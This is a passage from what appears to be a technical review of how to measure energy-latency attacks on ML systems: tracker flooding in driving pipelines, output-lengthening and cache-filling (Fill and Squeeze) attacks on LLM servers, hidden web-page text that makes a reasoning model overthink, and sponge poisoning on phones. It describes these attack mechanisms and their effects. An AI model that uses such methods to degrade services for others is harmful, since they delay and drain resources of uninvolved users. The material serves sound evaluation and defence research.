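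Detector time stayed within 1% of normal in every test, but tracking time rose. In one test with ByteTrack, a fixed pattern raised the average number of detections from RT-DETR from 22.8 to 65.4 per frame and the number of active tracks from 7.8 to 28.8. Tracking time rose from 3.06 to 6.80 milliseconds, a factor of 2.22. With YOLOv10, detections rose from 5.9 to 14.2 and tracking time rose by a factor of 1.59.

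The whole pipeline slowed by almost the same factor with both detectors, 1.22 with RT-DETR and 1.24 with YOLOv10, because RT-DETR itself takes longer to run. By the formula, tracking normally takes about 18% of the total time with RT-DETR and 41% with YOLOv10. Comparing tracking times alone would therefore make RT-DETR look more vulnerable than YOLOv10.

In these tests, the attack could change each colour value of a pixel by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. With this limit, the pipelines with ByteTrack missed no 33-millisecond deadlines. With a limit of 32, the strongest attack slowed the pipeline by a factor of 13.5 and made it miss every deadline, but the researchers treat this as a stress test. The next table shows results for YOLOv10 and several trackers with a limit of 16. The p99 is the time within which 99% of frames finish.

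| Tracker | End-to-end factor | p99 (ms) | Deadline-miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | 2.59 | 16 | 0% |
| BOT-SORT, without motion compensation | 2.95 | 19 | 0% |
| OC-SORT | 4.37 | 43 | 17% |
| DeepOCSORT | 4.41 | 41 | 30% |
| BOT-SORT, with motion compensation | 1.51 | 53 | 70% |

The pipeline with the smallest factor missed the most deadlines. BOT-SORT can correct for the camera's own movement, which takes roughly 12 to 21 milliseconds per frame regardless of the number of objects. This fixed time makes the relative increase in tracking time smaller, but it also uses up most of the slack before the deadline. With a limit of 4, the attack slowed this pipeline by only 1%, yet the pipeline still missed 7% of its deadlines. The stronger attack therefore accounted for roughly 63 of the 70 percentage points.

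The number of false detections varied considerably between tests. For RT-DETR with ByteTrack and a limit of 8, the end-to-end factor ranged from 1.05 to 1.22, depending on the frames and which fixed pattern the researchers had trained. Many of the false detections were of objects such as chairs and umbrellas. A driving system that discarded irrelevant classes before tracking would have less extra work, though the researchers did not test this.

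Capping the number of detections passed to the tracker also reduces the extra work, but it can remove real objects. Keeping only the ten most confident detections per frame lowered RT-DETR's end-to-end factor from 1.08 to 1.01. It also discarded 58% of the detections in ordinary frames, which is a large loss when the slowdown was only 8%. With YOLO26, which finds fewer objects, the same cap discarded only 5% of ordinary detections and lowered the factor from 1.17 to 1.10.

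All these factors assume that the detector and tracker take turns. A pipelined system starts detecting objects in the next frame while the tracker works on the current one, so its slowest stage determines the frame rate. RT-DETR takes about 14 milliseconds per frame, so raising the tracking time from 3 to 7 milliseconds would not reduce the frame rate, although each result would arrive 4 milliseconds later. If tracking took 28 milliseconds, the frame rate would halve. *TrackFlood* therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound for pipelined systems.

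### From a late result to a crash

In simulations with Baidu's Apollo driving software, SlowTrack caused crashes in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. It also slowed the pipeline 2.9 times as much as those attacks did, but delay may not have been the only cause of the additional crashes. On the Jetson AGX Orin, SlowTrack also reduced MOTA, a tracking accuracy score with a maximum of 100, from 57.19 to 1.08. A car that receives almost useless tracks might crash even if they arrive on time. Simulations that vary delay and tracking accuracy independently could separate the two effects.

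The crash rate also depends on what the car does while it waits for a perception result. Gu and colleagues cite SlowPerception, a projector-based attack that produced an average latency of 2.5 seconds and a collision rate of 97% in a simulated driving system. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car that follows its last plan for 2.5 seconds travels 35 metres without new information. A car that starts braking after 0.2 seconds without a fresh result travels less than 3 metres before slowing. At the same latency, the first car is more likely to hit something ahead, while the second may stop abruptly in traffic when the road is clear.

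## Measuring latency on devices and in shared services

In a car's camera pipeline, the system that processes an attacked frame is also the one delayed. On a shared server, an attacker's request may or may not delay other users' ordinary requests. A latency figure for a shared server is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose requests the researchers timed and which parts of the response time they included.

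### What a latency figure includes

Before a model runs, software prepares the input, for example by resizing an image or splitting text into tokens, and copies it to the accelerator's memory. Later stages, such as NMS or a safety filter, may process the model's output. A remote service adds network travel time in both directions and any time the request spends in a queue.

Gaikwad (2026), in *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, distinguishes three boundaries for a measurement. The model engine is only the software that runs the model. The application gateway adds authentication, rate limits and filters, and the compound system adds retrieval, tools and repeated model calls. Gaikwad requires figures from different boundaries to be adjusted before comparison. The document is one researcher's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards.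 The draft expired in July 2026 and has no official standing, but its definitions are unusually precise.

A wide timing boundary makes an attack look weaker because the total includes time that the attack does not change. If the boundary is too narrow, the measurement can leave out the part that slows down and miss the attack completely. In *TrackFlood*, the tracker slowed down while the detector's time hardly changed, so timing only the detector would not have revealed the attack.

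### Timing a model on an accelerator

The first few runs of a model are often slow because the software is still compiling routines and allocating memory, so testers should run the model several times before recording. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied an attack on a classifier split between a small device and the cloud. It ran 50 warm-up inferences and then timed 1,000, one image at a time with nothing else running on the chip.

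A CPU usually launches work on a GPU and carries on without waiting for the result. If the timer stops right after the launch, it records only how long the CPU took to launch the work. The program has to wait for the GPU to finish before it reads the clock, at both the start and the end of the interval. Without a wait between stages, the timer can also count one stage's time as part of another. If a detector's network takes 10 milliseconds on the GPU and NMS then takes 2 on the CPU, a timer around NMS alone may record nearly 12, because NMS cannot start until the network has finished.

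GPUs also change their clock frequency with temperature and power draw, so a second test can be slower just because the first one heated the chip. Fixing the frequency prevents most of this slowdown, and alternating normal and attacked inputs spreads any remaining drift over both. A long attack may itself heat the chip enough to slow it down, but measuring that requires a separate test with the usual clock settings.

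Batch size, the number of inputs the model processes together, has to be the same in both conditions. If a server returns a batch of eight texts only when all eight are complete, one 400-token output delays seven 20-token outputs. Language-model servers may also cache results for the beginning of a prompt they have already processed. Timing the same prompt repeatedly would then underestimate the delay for someone who sends it for the first time.

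### Why repeated timings are not repeated attacks

Timing one attacked input 1,000 times gives a precise figure for that input on that machine. The spread of the 1,000 readings is measurement noise, and it contains no information about how much the attack slows other inputs. For n inputs timed r times each, the standard error of the average is

standard error = √(b² ÷ n + w² ÷ (n × r))

where b is the standard deviation between inputs and w is the standard deviation between repeated timings of one input. Suppose b is 10 milliseconds and w is 2. Timing ten inputs 100 times each gives a standard error of 3.2 milliseconds. Timing 1,000 inputs once each also takes 1,000 measurements but gives a standard error of 0.3. More repeats cannot reduce the b² ÷ n term.

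An attack that applies one fixed pattern to every image needs to be tested with several patterns, because running one pattern on 1,000 images still tests only that pattern. In one test of Gu and colleagues' main attack, 999 of 1,000 images went to the cloud. They similarly note that the 95% confidence interval, 99.44% to 100%, doesn't cover variation between attack runs with different random seeds, or between models or datasets.

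### Measures for language-model services

Many language-model services display their output as they generate it, so users experience the wait for the first word separately from the speed of the rest. Time to first token (TTFT) is the time from sending a request to receiving the first output token. It includes any time in a queue as well as the time needed to process the prompt. Time per output token (TPOT) is the average interval between tokens after that:

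TPOT = (end-to-end latency − TTFT) ÷ (number of output tokens − 1)

Software tools can report different TTFTs for the same response. Some services first send an empty token, and NVIDIA's *Metrics* explains that the company's AIPerf tool ignores it. A tool that counts the empty token would report a shorter TTFT.

MLPerf Inference, a widely used set of speed tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons, sets limits on both measures. For GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model, MLCommons (2026) requires a 99th-percentile TTFT of at most 3 seconds and a TPOT of at most 80 milliseconds in the server scenario. In the interactive scenario, the limits are 2 seconds and 15 milliseconds.

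A service can meet these limits throughout an output-length attack, because TTFT and TPOT measure how fast it generates text and don't depend on when it stops. The benchmark's average output is 1,250 tokens, which would take about 103 seconds at the server limits. If an attack made the output ten times as long, the request would take almost 17 minutes with the same TTFT and TPOT.

Dividing end-to-end latency by the number of output tokens can make the attack look like an improvement. With a TTFT of 1 second and a TPOT of 40 milliseconds, a 20-token answer takes 1.76 seconds, or 88 milliseconds per token. A 400-token answer takes 16.96 seconds, or 42 milliseconds per token.

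A service's throughput can be measured in output tokens or requests completed per second. A server that generates 2,000 tokens per second can complete ten 200-token answers each second, or one 2,000-token answer. An attack that lengthens answers from 200 to 2,000 tokens can therefore cut request throughput by 90% without changing token throughput.

Goodput counts only the requests that succeed and meet the service's limits:

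goodput = throughput × share of requests that meet the limits

Goodput should exclude the attacker's requests when it is used to measure harm to users. Suppose a server completes 20 requests per second, half of them from an attacker, and 80% of the ordinary requests meet the limits. Goodput for ordinary users is then 8 requests per second. If all the attacker's requests also meet the limits, including them raises the figure to 18.

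Tail latency, such as the p99, describes the slowest responses, which an average can hide. Gaikwad recommends at least 1,000 samples for a p99 and 10,000 for a p99.9. With 1,000 samples, only ten lie above the p99, and with 100, the p99 depends on one or two responses.

All these measures also depend on how the test sends its requests. The single-stream scenario described in MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* measures 90th-percentile latency, and its load generator sends each query only after the system has completed the previous one, so no queue can form. To find out what happens when a service can't keep up, testers have to send requests at a set rate whether or not earlier ones have finished.

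### How a queue amplifies a small increase

Suppose a server handles one request at a time, with an average service time of S. Its load, ρ, is the number of requests arriving per second multiplied by S, or the share of time the server is busy. If requests arrive at random and service times vary according to an exponential distribution, the average wait is ρ × S ÷ (1 − ρ). Adding the service time itself gives

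average response time = S ÷ (1 − ρ)

At a load of 0.4, the average response takes 1.67 × S. If twice as many requests arrive, the load is 0.8 and the response takes 5 × S, which is 3 times as long. If the load starts at 0.45 instead, doubling it to 0.9 raises the response time from 1.82 × S to 10 × S, a factor of 5.5. This small difference in the initial load nearly doubles the slowdown factor, so a paper that reports a slowdown under load has to state the initial load.

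The formula no longer applies when an attack makes a few requests extremely long. For any distribution of service times, the average wait is

average wait = λ × E[S²] ÷ (2 × (1 − ρ))

where λ is the number of arrivals per second and E[S²] is the average of the squared service times. Squaring gives long requests a disproportionate effect. Suppose one request arrives every 4 seconds on average and each takes 1 second, so the average wait is 0.17 seconds. If an attacker sends one request in every 100 and makes it take 100 seconds, the load only rises from 0.25 to 0.50, but the average wait rises to 25 seconds, about 150 times as long. On such a server, long outputs would be a serious problem for everyone.

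### Fill and Squeeze

Modern language-model servers avoid most of this delay through continuous batching. They generate text for many requests at once and can change the batch after every decoder step, so a short request can start and finish while a long one is still running. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested how well this protects other users. They ran Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on vLLM, a popular open-source serving system, with up to 16 requests in a batch. When 50 to 75% of requests came from LoopLLM, an attack that produces very long outputs, ordinary users' TTFT rose by only about 3 to 5.7%. Their TPOT rose by about 7% because all requests share the GPU's memory bandwidth.

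According to their analysis, while the server has free memory and isn't overloaded, an attacker's request delays another user's first token by at most the processing time of the attacker's prompt divided by the batch size. With a batch of 16 and a prompt that takes 100 milliseconds to process, the delay is at most about 6 milliseconds, however long the attacker's output becomes.

This protection fails when the cache of intermediate results fills the GPU's memory. By default, vLLM admits requests in order of arrival. If the next request does not fit, all the requests behind it wait, even those that would fit. If running requests need more memory than is left, the server evicts one and later repeats the work already done for it. Wang and colleagues' Fill and Squeeze attack keeps the cache nearly full so that requests are repeatedly blocked and evicted.

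The table shows the average TTFT for ordinary users in the main experiment, with the number of evictions in brackets. Engorgio, ExtendAttack and LoopLLM all lengthen outputs without responding to the server's state. The Fill and Squeeze results are for the version that uses plain-text prompts.

| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 s (0) | 0.13 s (0) | 0.08 s (0) |
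| Engorgio | 0.12 s (0) | 0.13 s (0) | 0.10 s (0) |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 s (1,104) | 3.46 s (3,414) | 1.07 s (89) |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 s (538) | 10.55 s (3,179) | 13.29 s (773) |
| Fill and Squeeze | 11.05 s (618) | 97.83 s (1,367) | 5.31 s (1,098) |

The paper's headline range for the increase in TTFT, 75 to 742 times, covers Qwen and Gemma. On DeepSeek the factor was 68, and ExtendAttack delayed users more than Fill and Squeeze did. In Wang and colleagues' table, LoopLLM and ExtendAttack delayed other users considerably on all three models once they used enough memory to cause evictions. This suggests that the paper is too broad in describing attacks based on output length as largely ineffective against modern servers. Engorgio caused no evictions and had almost no effect on TTFT, although it sent Qwen 4,613 requests, compared with 180 for Fill and Squeeze. Output length and the number of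 attack requests therefore don't predict the harm to other users unless one also knows how full the cache is.

Counting evictions can't replace measuring latency either. On Gemma, LoopLLM caused two and a half times as many evictions as Fill and Squeeze, but the average time to first token (TTFT) under LoopLLM was about 1/28 as long.

LoopLLM's result on the DeepSeek model also shows how a p99 can miss severe delays. The average TTFT was 1.07 seconds but the p99 was 0.56 seconds, so the slowest 1% of requests must have waited more than 50 seconds on average. On Qwen, by contrast, the same attack gave an average of 1.80 seconds and a p99 of 58 seconds. Reporting the average, the p99 and the maximum together would keep readers from misjudging the delays in either case.

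The size of these effects depends on the server's spare memory and its scheduling rules. When Wang and colleagues spread the model over four GPUs instead of two, the added memory greatly reduced the delay, and with eight GPUs the attack no longer worked. They also expect the attack to be weaker if each customer has a memory quota or if the scheduler lets small requests go ahead of large ones.

### GateDrain

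*GateDrain* describes an attack that overloads a shared service without increasing the number of user requests. A small classifier on each device classifies an image if it is confident, which takes 1.30 milliseconds. Otherwise, the device sends the image to a larger classifier in the cloud, which takes 27.4 milliseconds on an A100 GPU. The attack slightly alters images to lower the small classifier's confidence. This raised the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%, so each attacked request created 2.16 times as much cloud demand on average.

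The effect on other users comes from a simulation that used the measured A100 times but left out network delay. The simulated cloud server handled one request at a time and held at most 64, including the one in progress. Clients submitted 50 images per second in total. The attacker controlled only half of these images, so the load on the cloud rose by a factor of about 1.6, from 0.63 to 1.00. The table shows the p99 latency for ordinary users' images that the cloud accepted.

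| When images arrive | p99 without attack | p99 under attack | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 166 ms | 1,737 ms | 10.46 |
| At regular intervals, all clients together | 757 ms | 1,712 ms | 2.26 |
| At regular intervals, clients at different times | 133 ms | 1,702 ms | 12.8 |
| In bursts of four | 302 ms | 1,643 ms | 5.44 |

The p99 under attack is almost the same in every row, so the factor ranges from 2.26 to 12.8 mainly because the benign baseline varies. When all clients send images at the same moment, some wait a long time even without an attack, so the attack increases p99 by a smaller factor.

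The capacity of the queue probably explains why the attacked values are so similar. If the server holds 64 requests and each takes 27.4 milliseconds, the last one finishes after about 1,754 milliseconds, and all four attacked values are close to this approximate ceiling. In further tests with the same request rate and the same attack on the classifier, Gu and colleagues increased the capacity fourfold, from 32 to 128 requests, and the factor rose almost fourfold, from 5.16 to 20.30.

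Once the queue is full, the server rejects new requests, and the p99 excludes them. At 60 images per second, it rejected about 16% of the ordinary users' images that devices tried to send to the cloud. A shorter queue would lower the p99 but increase rejections, so latency figures for an overloaded service should include the rejection rate. The p99 also excludes the roughly 54% of ordinary images that devices process without the cloud, which the attack does not delay.

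The effect was much smaller at lower loads. With 40 images per second instead of 50, the p99 rose by a factor of 2.66, and with 30 it rose by 1.60. Gu and colleagues did not test a server that processes images in batches or a service that adds machines when demand rises. Either could keep the load further from capacity.

### The attacker's latency and other users' latency

When an attacked input triggers extra decoder steps or network layers, the response to that input takes longer. In the Azure translator test, the researchers timed their own requests, so the factor of 6,000 applies to those requests and is not evidence that other customers waited longer. Most of the output-length results also provide no evidence of delays for other customers. Such attacks may still raise a provider's electricity bill or reduce the capacity it can sell.

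The attacker and the person who waits for an attacked request can be different people. In *OverThink*, the attacker hides text in a web page, and the user whose model reads the page waits for the answer.

Other users' latency consists of their ordinary service time, any extra time in a queue, and any slowdown from sharing the hardware. The TTFT figures for Fill and Squeeze and the p99 figures for GateDrain measure this latency, since they include only ordinary users' requests. An average over all requests would mix it with the latency of the attack requests. Suppose half of a server's requests are attacks that take 60 seconds each, while ordinary requests slow down from 2 seconds to 2.1. The overall average rises more than 15-fold, from 2 to about 31 seconds, although ordinary users wait only 5% longer.

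Extra traffic delays other users even if every request is normal. *GateDrain* separates this delay from the delay caused by the altered images by keeping the number of requests fixed and changing only whether the attacker's half of the requests contains normal or altered images. Comparing a server under attack with one that receives no requests from the attacker would combine the two delays.

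## Measuring energy and battery drain

Besides delaying other users, an attacked request uses electricity that the operator pays for, and if the model runs on a phone, it drains the owner's battery. Latency is not a reliable measure of this energy use, because energy also depends on power. A chip that draws 100 watts for 2 seconds uses 200 joules, and so does one that draws 200 watts for 1 second.

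*Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization* (Ni, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case. Under the Verbose Images attack, two models that describe pictures had almost the same latency on an RTX 3090 GPU, 10.7 seconds for InstructBLIP and 10.9 for Qwen2.5-VL, but InstructBLIP used an estimated 1,531 joules and Qwen2.5-VL an estimated 2,898.

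### What each instrument covers

Published energy figures for computers come mainly from four kinds of instrument, each of which covers a different part of the system.

| Source | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator simulator | The operations and memory accesses of a modelled chip | Anything missing from the model, such as overheating, and the rest of the device |
| Processor counters (RAPL) | The processor and, on some machines, main memory | Graphics card, storage, fans and power-supply losses |
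| GPU readings (NVML) | Usually the whole graphics card | Processor, main memory, the server's fans and power-supply losses |
| External meter | Everything powered through the metered connection | How much each component or program used |

A simulator, such as the one used for zero-skipping, gives the same result every time for the same input, so it can detect a 1% difference that noise would hide on a physical chip. But if its assumed energy per operation is wrong, repeating the test will not reveal the error.

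RAPL (Running Average Power Limit) is an Intel interface that keeps a running total of the energy a processor has used. A program reads the total before and after a task and subtracts to find the energy used in between. NVML (NVIDIA Management Library) reports a graphics card's power and, on many cards, a running total of its energy. Readings from both include any other work the component is doing at the time.

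The choice of instrument can hide an attack's effect. If a detector runs on the graphics card and its tracker runs on the processor, an attack that floods the tracker mostly increases the processor's energy use, which NVML does not measure. Adding the RAPL reading for the processor to the NVML reading for the graphics card covers both. An external meter already includes both components, so adding its reading to the other two would count the same energy twice.

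### Sampling and idle power

When an instrument reports power and not a running total, software has to take repeated readings and add them up:

energy ≈ Σ (power reading × time until the next reading)

Estimating energy from periodic power readings works badly for short inferences. Suppose a GPU draws 250 watts for a 20-millisecond inference and then 50 watts for 80 milliseconds while it waits. It uses 5 + 4 = 9 joules. If the software reads the power once every 100 milliseconds and multiplies by that interval, it records 25 joules when the reading falls within the inference and 5 joules when it falls in the wait.

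The usual remedy is to run the inference many times in a row and divide the total energy by the number of runs. Five hundred of these inferences take 10 seconds, enough for 100 power readings. The result applies to a continuously busy chip, which may be hotter than one that handles an occasional request.

The measured increase in energy depends on whether idle energy is counted. Suppose a device draws 30 watts when idle and 150 watts during inference, and receives one request per minute. A normal request takes 1 second and an attacked one takes 10. The energy used during inference rises from 150 to 1,500 joules, a factor of 10. Over the whole minute, energy rises from 1,920 to 3,000 joules, a factor of 1.56, because the device draws 30 watts for the rest of the time. The electricity bill reflects the smaller factor because it includes idle energy.

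The attack adds 1,080 joules per minute (9 extra seconds × 120 watts above idle). Gu and colleagues recommend counting only this added energy as damage to the victim, and excluding the energy used in normal operation.

### A GPU estimate from one reading per run

Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization, an attack by Ni and colleagues, slightly alters a picture and rewrites the visible prompt, which can grow to 200 words. Ni and colleagues tested it on five models, with output limited to 512 tokens, and report that it multiplied energy use by more than 5.3 on Qwen2.5-VL and more than 32.7 on BLIP-2. Prompt length alone did not explain the increase, since a neutral prompt with the same 200-word limit multiplied energy use by at most 2.04 in their tests.

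In one study, researchers took one NVML power reading at the end of each run, averaged the readings over three runs of the same input, and multiplied that average by the average latency. They describe the resulting energy figure as an estimate for relative comparison, not a sum of power over time. They took the method from the Verbose Images paper.

Taking one power reading per run can distort an amplification factor even when each reading is accurate. Suppose a model draws 300 watts for 1 second while it processes the picture and prompt, and then 150 watts while it generates text. If it generates for 1 second, it uses 450 joules, but multiplying a final reading of 150 watts by the 2-second run time gives an estimate of 300. If an attack makes it generate for 9 seconds, it uses 1,650 joules and the estimate is 1,500. The true factor is 3.7 and the estimated factor is 5, because the estimate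 omits a larger share of the short run's energy.

The published baselines also vary enough to change the attack's energy factor. On ImageNet, BLIP-2 used an estimated 81.5 joules for a normal picture and 60.3 for one with random noise, although its captions averaged about seven words in both cases. With the noisy pictures as the baseline, the factor would be 44 instead of 32.7. The attack clearly increased energy use a great deal, but the third digit of the factor has little meaning.

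The search keeps the picture and prompt with the highest estimated energy, and the highest of many noisy estimates is likely to be too high. To avoid this exaggeration, Ni and colleagues measured the chosen input again from scratch and reported only the new values.

### Factors, joules and GPU-hours

Ni and colleagues also report the GPU time that attacks add on a shared server:

added GPU-hours per 1,000 requests = 1,000 × (attacked time − normal time) ÷ 3,600

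with both times in seconds. This is an absolute measure, so a very short normal answer cannot inflate it. The table compares it with other measures for two models on photographs from MS COCO, a standard collection. The added energy is calculated from the published joules.

| Measure | BLIP-2 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per request, normal → attacked | 67 → 2,324 J | 946 → 5,459 J |
| Energy factor | 34.5 | 5.8 |
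| Latency factor | 46.6 | 5.2 |
| Added GPU-hours per 1,000 requests | 4.92 | 6.60 |
| Added energy per 1,000 requests | 0.63 kWh | 1.25 kWh |

BLIP-2 has by far the larger energy factor, but an attacked request to Qwen2.5-VL adds twice as much energy as one to BLIP-2. Ranking the models by GPU-hours gives the same order as ranking them by added energy, but it understates the gap because Qwen2.5-VL also drew more power. The GPU-hours come from a separate server test. Qwen2.5-VL's figure would be about 5.4 if it were calculated from the latencies of single requests.

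The factor still matters for capacity. Ni and colleagues sent normal requests that kept four GPUs busy 80% of the time, then added attacked ones. The server running BLIP-2 became overloaded when attacks made up between 0.50% and 0.75% of requests, while the one running Qwen2.5-VL could handle 4% but not 5%. An operator provides enough GPUs for normal requests, so requests that take 47 times as long as usual use up the spare capacity sooner than requests that take five times as long.

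The energy figures cover only the GPU that runs the model. In another test, a safety filter checked prompts on a separate GPU, and Ni and colleagues included the filter's delay in the latency but did not report its energy use. When they sent attacked inputs to two commercial services, they could measure only output length, which rose by a median factor of 1.07 on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 1.12 on a larger Qwen model. An outsider cannot convert these factors into energy without knowing what hardware the provider uses and how it batches requests.

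### Dividing a batch's energy

In the server test, each GPU handled one request at a time, so all the energy it used was used for that request. A server that processes requests in batches has one power reading for the whole batch, which can reasonably be divided among the requests in more than one way.

Suppose every decoder step uses 6 joules, whether the batch holds one request or eight. (A step for eight requests really uses somewhat more.) A batch of eight normal 50-token requests takes 50 steps and 300 joules, or 37.5 joules per request. Now suppose an attack lengthens one output to 400 tokens and no new requests arrive. The server runs 400 steps and uses 2,400 joules. The table shows three ways to divide this energy and gives the attacked request's share as a multiple of 37.5 joules.

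| Method of division | Each ordinary request | Attacked request | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally among the requests | 300 J | 300 J | 8 |
| In proportion to output tokens | 160 J | 1,280 J | 34 |
| Each step's energy shared by the requests still running | 37.5 J | 2,137.5 J | 57 |

The attack adds 2,100 joules in every row, but only the last method assigns all of them to the attacked request. The other two make ordinary requests appear to use more energy, although the server did no extra work for them.

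On a busy server, new requests would take the other seven places as soon as the ordinary requests finished. The long request would then use an eighth of every step, or 300 joules in total, and the attack would add 262.5 joules instead of 2,100. Because the same long output adds eight times as much energy on an otherwise idle server as on a full one, the benign baseline has to match the attack test in the number of simultaneous requests as well as in batch size, as Gu and colleagues recommend.

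An operator can avoid choosing a method by measuring the whole server's energy for the same set of requests with and without the attack, then subtracting. The difference is the energy the attack added, but it does not show which ordinary requests the attack affected.

### From joules to battery life

A battery's capacity is usually given as electric charge, in milliampere-hours (mAh). Multiplying it by the average voltage gives energy:

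energy in watt-hours = capacity in mAh ÷ 1,000 × average voltage

A 4,600 mAh phone battery with an average voltage of 3.85 volts stores about 17.7 watt-hours, or 64 kilojoules. Comparing devices requires voltage as well as charge, because a battery at twice the voltage stores twice the energy for the same number of milliampere-hours.

For example, a 15 watt-hour battery holds 54 kilojoules, enough for 27,000 inferences at 2 joules each if nothing else draws power. An attack that raises the energy per inference by a factor of 30, to 60 joules, would reduce that number to 900.

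A phone also has to power its screen, radio and other programs. Suppose these draw 1 watt on average and the phone runs one inference per minute. Normally it uses 60 + 2 = 62 joules per minute, and the battery lasts about 14.5 hours. Under attack it uses 60 + 60 = 120 joules per minute, and the battery lasts 7.5 hours. The thirtyfold increase in inference energy roughly halves the battery life. The calculation is the same as for a pipeline in which an attack slows one stage:

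drain factor = 1 + g × (A − 1)

where A is the amplification factor for inference energy and g is the share of the device's normal energy use that goes on inference. A phone that runs the model constantly has a g close to 1, so its battery drains almost A times as fast.

An older battery that has lost a fifth of its original capacity would supply 21,600 normal inferences or 720 attacked ones. The ratio is still 30, but each joule lowers the displayed battery percentage by 1.25 times as much as when the battery was new. Tests that compare battery percentages should therefore do both runs on the same phone, close together in time.

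Feng and colleagues, who extended NMTSloth, found in a case study on mobile devices that attacked inputs drained more than 30 times as much "battery power" as normal ones. This most plausibly means energy per input, since a phone that normally draws several watts could not draw 30 times as much. The figure is close to the factor of 31.5 for CPU energy in NMTSloth's strongest result for a single replaced token. Both figures compare attacked inputs with normal ones and do not measure battery life.

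### Sponge poisoning on two phones

Sponge poisoning affects every input, so an attacker does not need to send anything to the phone. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested it on two phones, one with Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 chip and a 4,600 mAh battery, and the other with the older Snapdragon 845. An app classified CIFAR-10 images continuously with MobileNetV2 or MobileNetV3. The phones were in flight mode, with their screens at minimum brightness and other programs closed.

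Wang and colleagues recorded the fall in battery level. They also read the battery's current and voltage through Android after every 100 images, which allows a second estimate of energy. The table compares the two methods for MobileNetV3 under the strongest poisoning setting. The last column is calculated from the published average power and running time.

| Chip and network | Battery used, clean → poisoned | Factor from battery level | Factor from current and voltage |
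|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Gen 1, MobileNetV3 | 16% → 21% | 1.31 | 1.02 |
| 8 Gen 1, MobileNetV2 | 16% → 20% | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 845, MobileNetV3 | 16% → 18% | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 845, MobileNetV2 | 14% → 16% | 1.14 | 1.00 |

Based on battery level, poisoning appeared to raise energy consumption by up to 31%, but the electrical readings show almost no change. In the first row, the poisoned model drew about 10% more power but finished about 8% sooner, so its total energy use barely changed. Measuring latency alone would have made the poisoned model seem to use less energy.

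Most of the disagreement in that row comes from the clean run. Its current readings add up to about 1,040 mAh, or 23% of the battery's capacity, but the battery level fell by only 16%. For the poisoned model, the readings give 23.5% and the level fell by 21%. The level shown on a phone's screen is an estimate rounded to a whole per cent, and many phones keep showing 100% for a while after charging. An unusually small fall in the clean run would make any attack look stronger.

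The current and voltage readings come from the phone's own battery-monitoring chip and could miss short peaks between samples. The paper's power columns are labelled in milliwatts, which would mean the phone drew more than 6 kilowatts. If the values are instead in microwatts, the power is a plausible 6.3 watts and agrees with the listed current and voltage.

Wang and colleagues conclude that newer chips with more advanced accelerators may be more vulnerable, but draw no firm conclusion about the Snapdragon 845. The two methods disagree, so the result for the newer chip is also uncertain. Repeated runs in alternating order, with an external meter in place of the battery, would show whether the 5-point difference is real.

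The study also used the discharge rate, the percentage of the battery drained per hour. For MobileNetV3 on the newer phone, the median rate rose from 36% to 45% per hour, which would empty a full battery in 2.2 hours instead of 2.8. These figures came from Google's Battery Historian, which reports the rate in steps, such as 36, 40, 45 and 52. A small change in consumption may therefore not appear at all, or appear as a jump of several percentage points.

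Android's estimates for individual apps are even less precise. If a component uses 100 mAh in 20 minutes and an app uses it for 10 of those minutes, Android assigns the app 50 mAh, even if the app worked the component much harder than other programs did. This can hide an attack that raises power without taking longer. Dividing a batch's energy poses the same problem.

During a continuous test, a phone can heat up and slow its processor to limit its temperature, which lowers its power draw. On the newer phone, the clean MobileNetV3 drew 9.3 watts during the first ten passes through the images and 6.3 watts afterwards, once the processor had slowed. Wang and colleagues therefore reported the first ten passes separately. An average over all the passes would depend on the length of the test.

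Brachemi Meftah and colleagues write that earlier research has shown energy-latency attacks can "effectively drain the battery life" of a phone. In one of the two works they cite, the sponge-poisoning paper by Cinà and colleagues, the energy ratios came from a simulator of a custom accelerator, not from a phone.

### A wearable-sensor test on a desktop computer

Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues (2025), in *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*, studied small models that recognise activities such as walking from motion-sensor data. They poisoned the models during training and then tested pruning, which removes weights or whole neurons, as a defence. They ran the models on a Windows desktop with a Core i7 processor and an RTX 4070 Ti SUPER graphics card, and estimated their energy use with the Python package CodeCarbon. The paper presents faster battery drain as a consequence of the attack, but the experiments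 used no battery or wearable device.

These models need so little computation that some of the energy readings were zero. Hasan and colleagues attribute this to the precision of CodeCarbon, which they used to report energy in kilowatt-hours. Two joules is about 0.00000056 kilowatt-hours, and one inference by a small sensor model may use far less. As with deadline misses, the amplification factor is undefined when the benign baseline is zero. The absolute change would also be unreliable here, because the computer used energy that the software didn't register. Running the model thousands of times per reading would have avoided the problem.

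Apart from these zeros, energy and latency rose with the share of poisoned training samples, and pruning 10% of the neurons lowered both while keeping accuracy similar. But pruning also lowered them for clean models, so testing whether it removes the attack's effect requires comparing a pruned poisoned model with an equally pruned clean one. If a poisoned model's energy falls from 4 to 2 units and a clean model's from 2 to 1, pruning has halved both, but the poisoned model still uses twice as much energy as the clean one.

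Hasan and colleagues found that pruning individual weights reduced latency more consistently than pruning neurons. This result is harder to explain, because ordinary GPU code still multiplies weights that are set to zero, whereas removing a neuron makes the matrix smaller. Differences this close to the limit of the measurement may be noise. They are also weak evidence about a wearable, whose processor, idle power and battery are all different.

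## From energy to greenhouse gas emissions

Two attacks that increase energy use by the same amount can cause different amounts of greenhouse gas emissions, because emissions also depend on where and when the electricity is generated. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues name emissions, along with energy and latency, as a tangible basis for comparing attacks, but none of the 16 metrics in their survey's table measures emissions. The emissions figures in their introduction are for training models, such as 652.3 kilograms of CO2 for the language model BERT.

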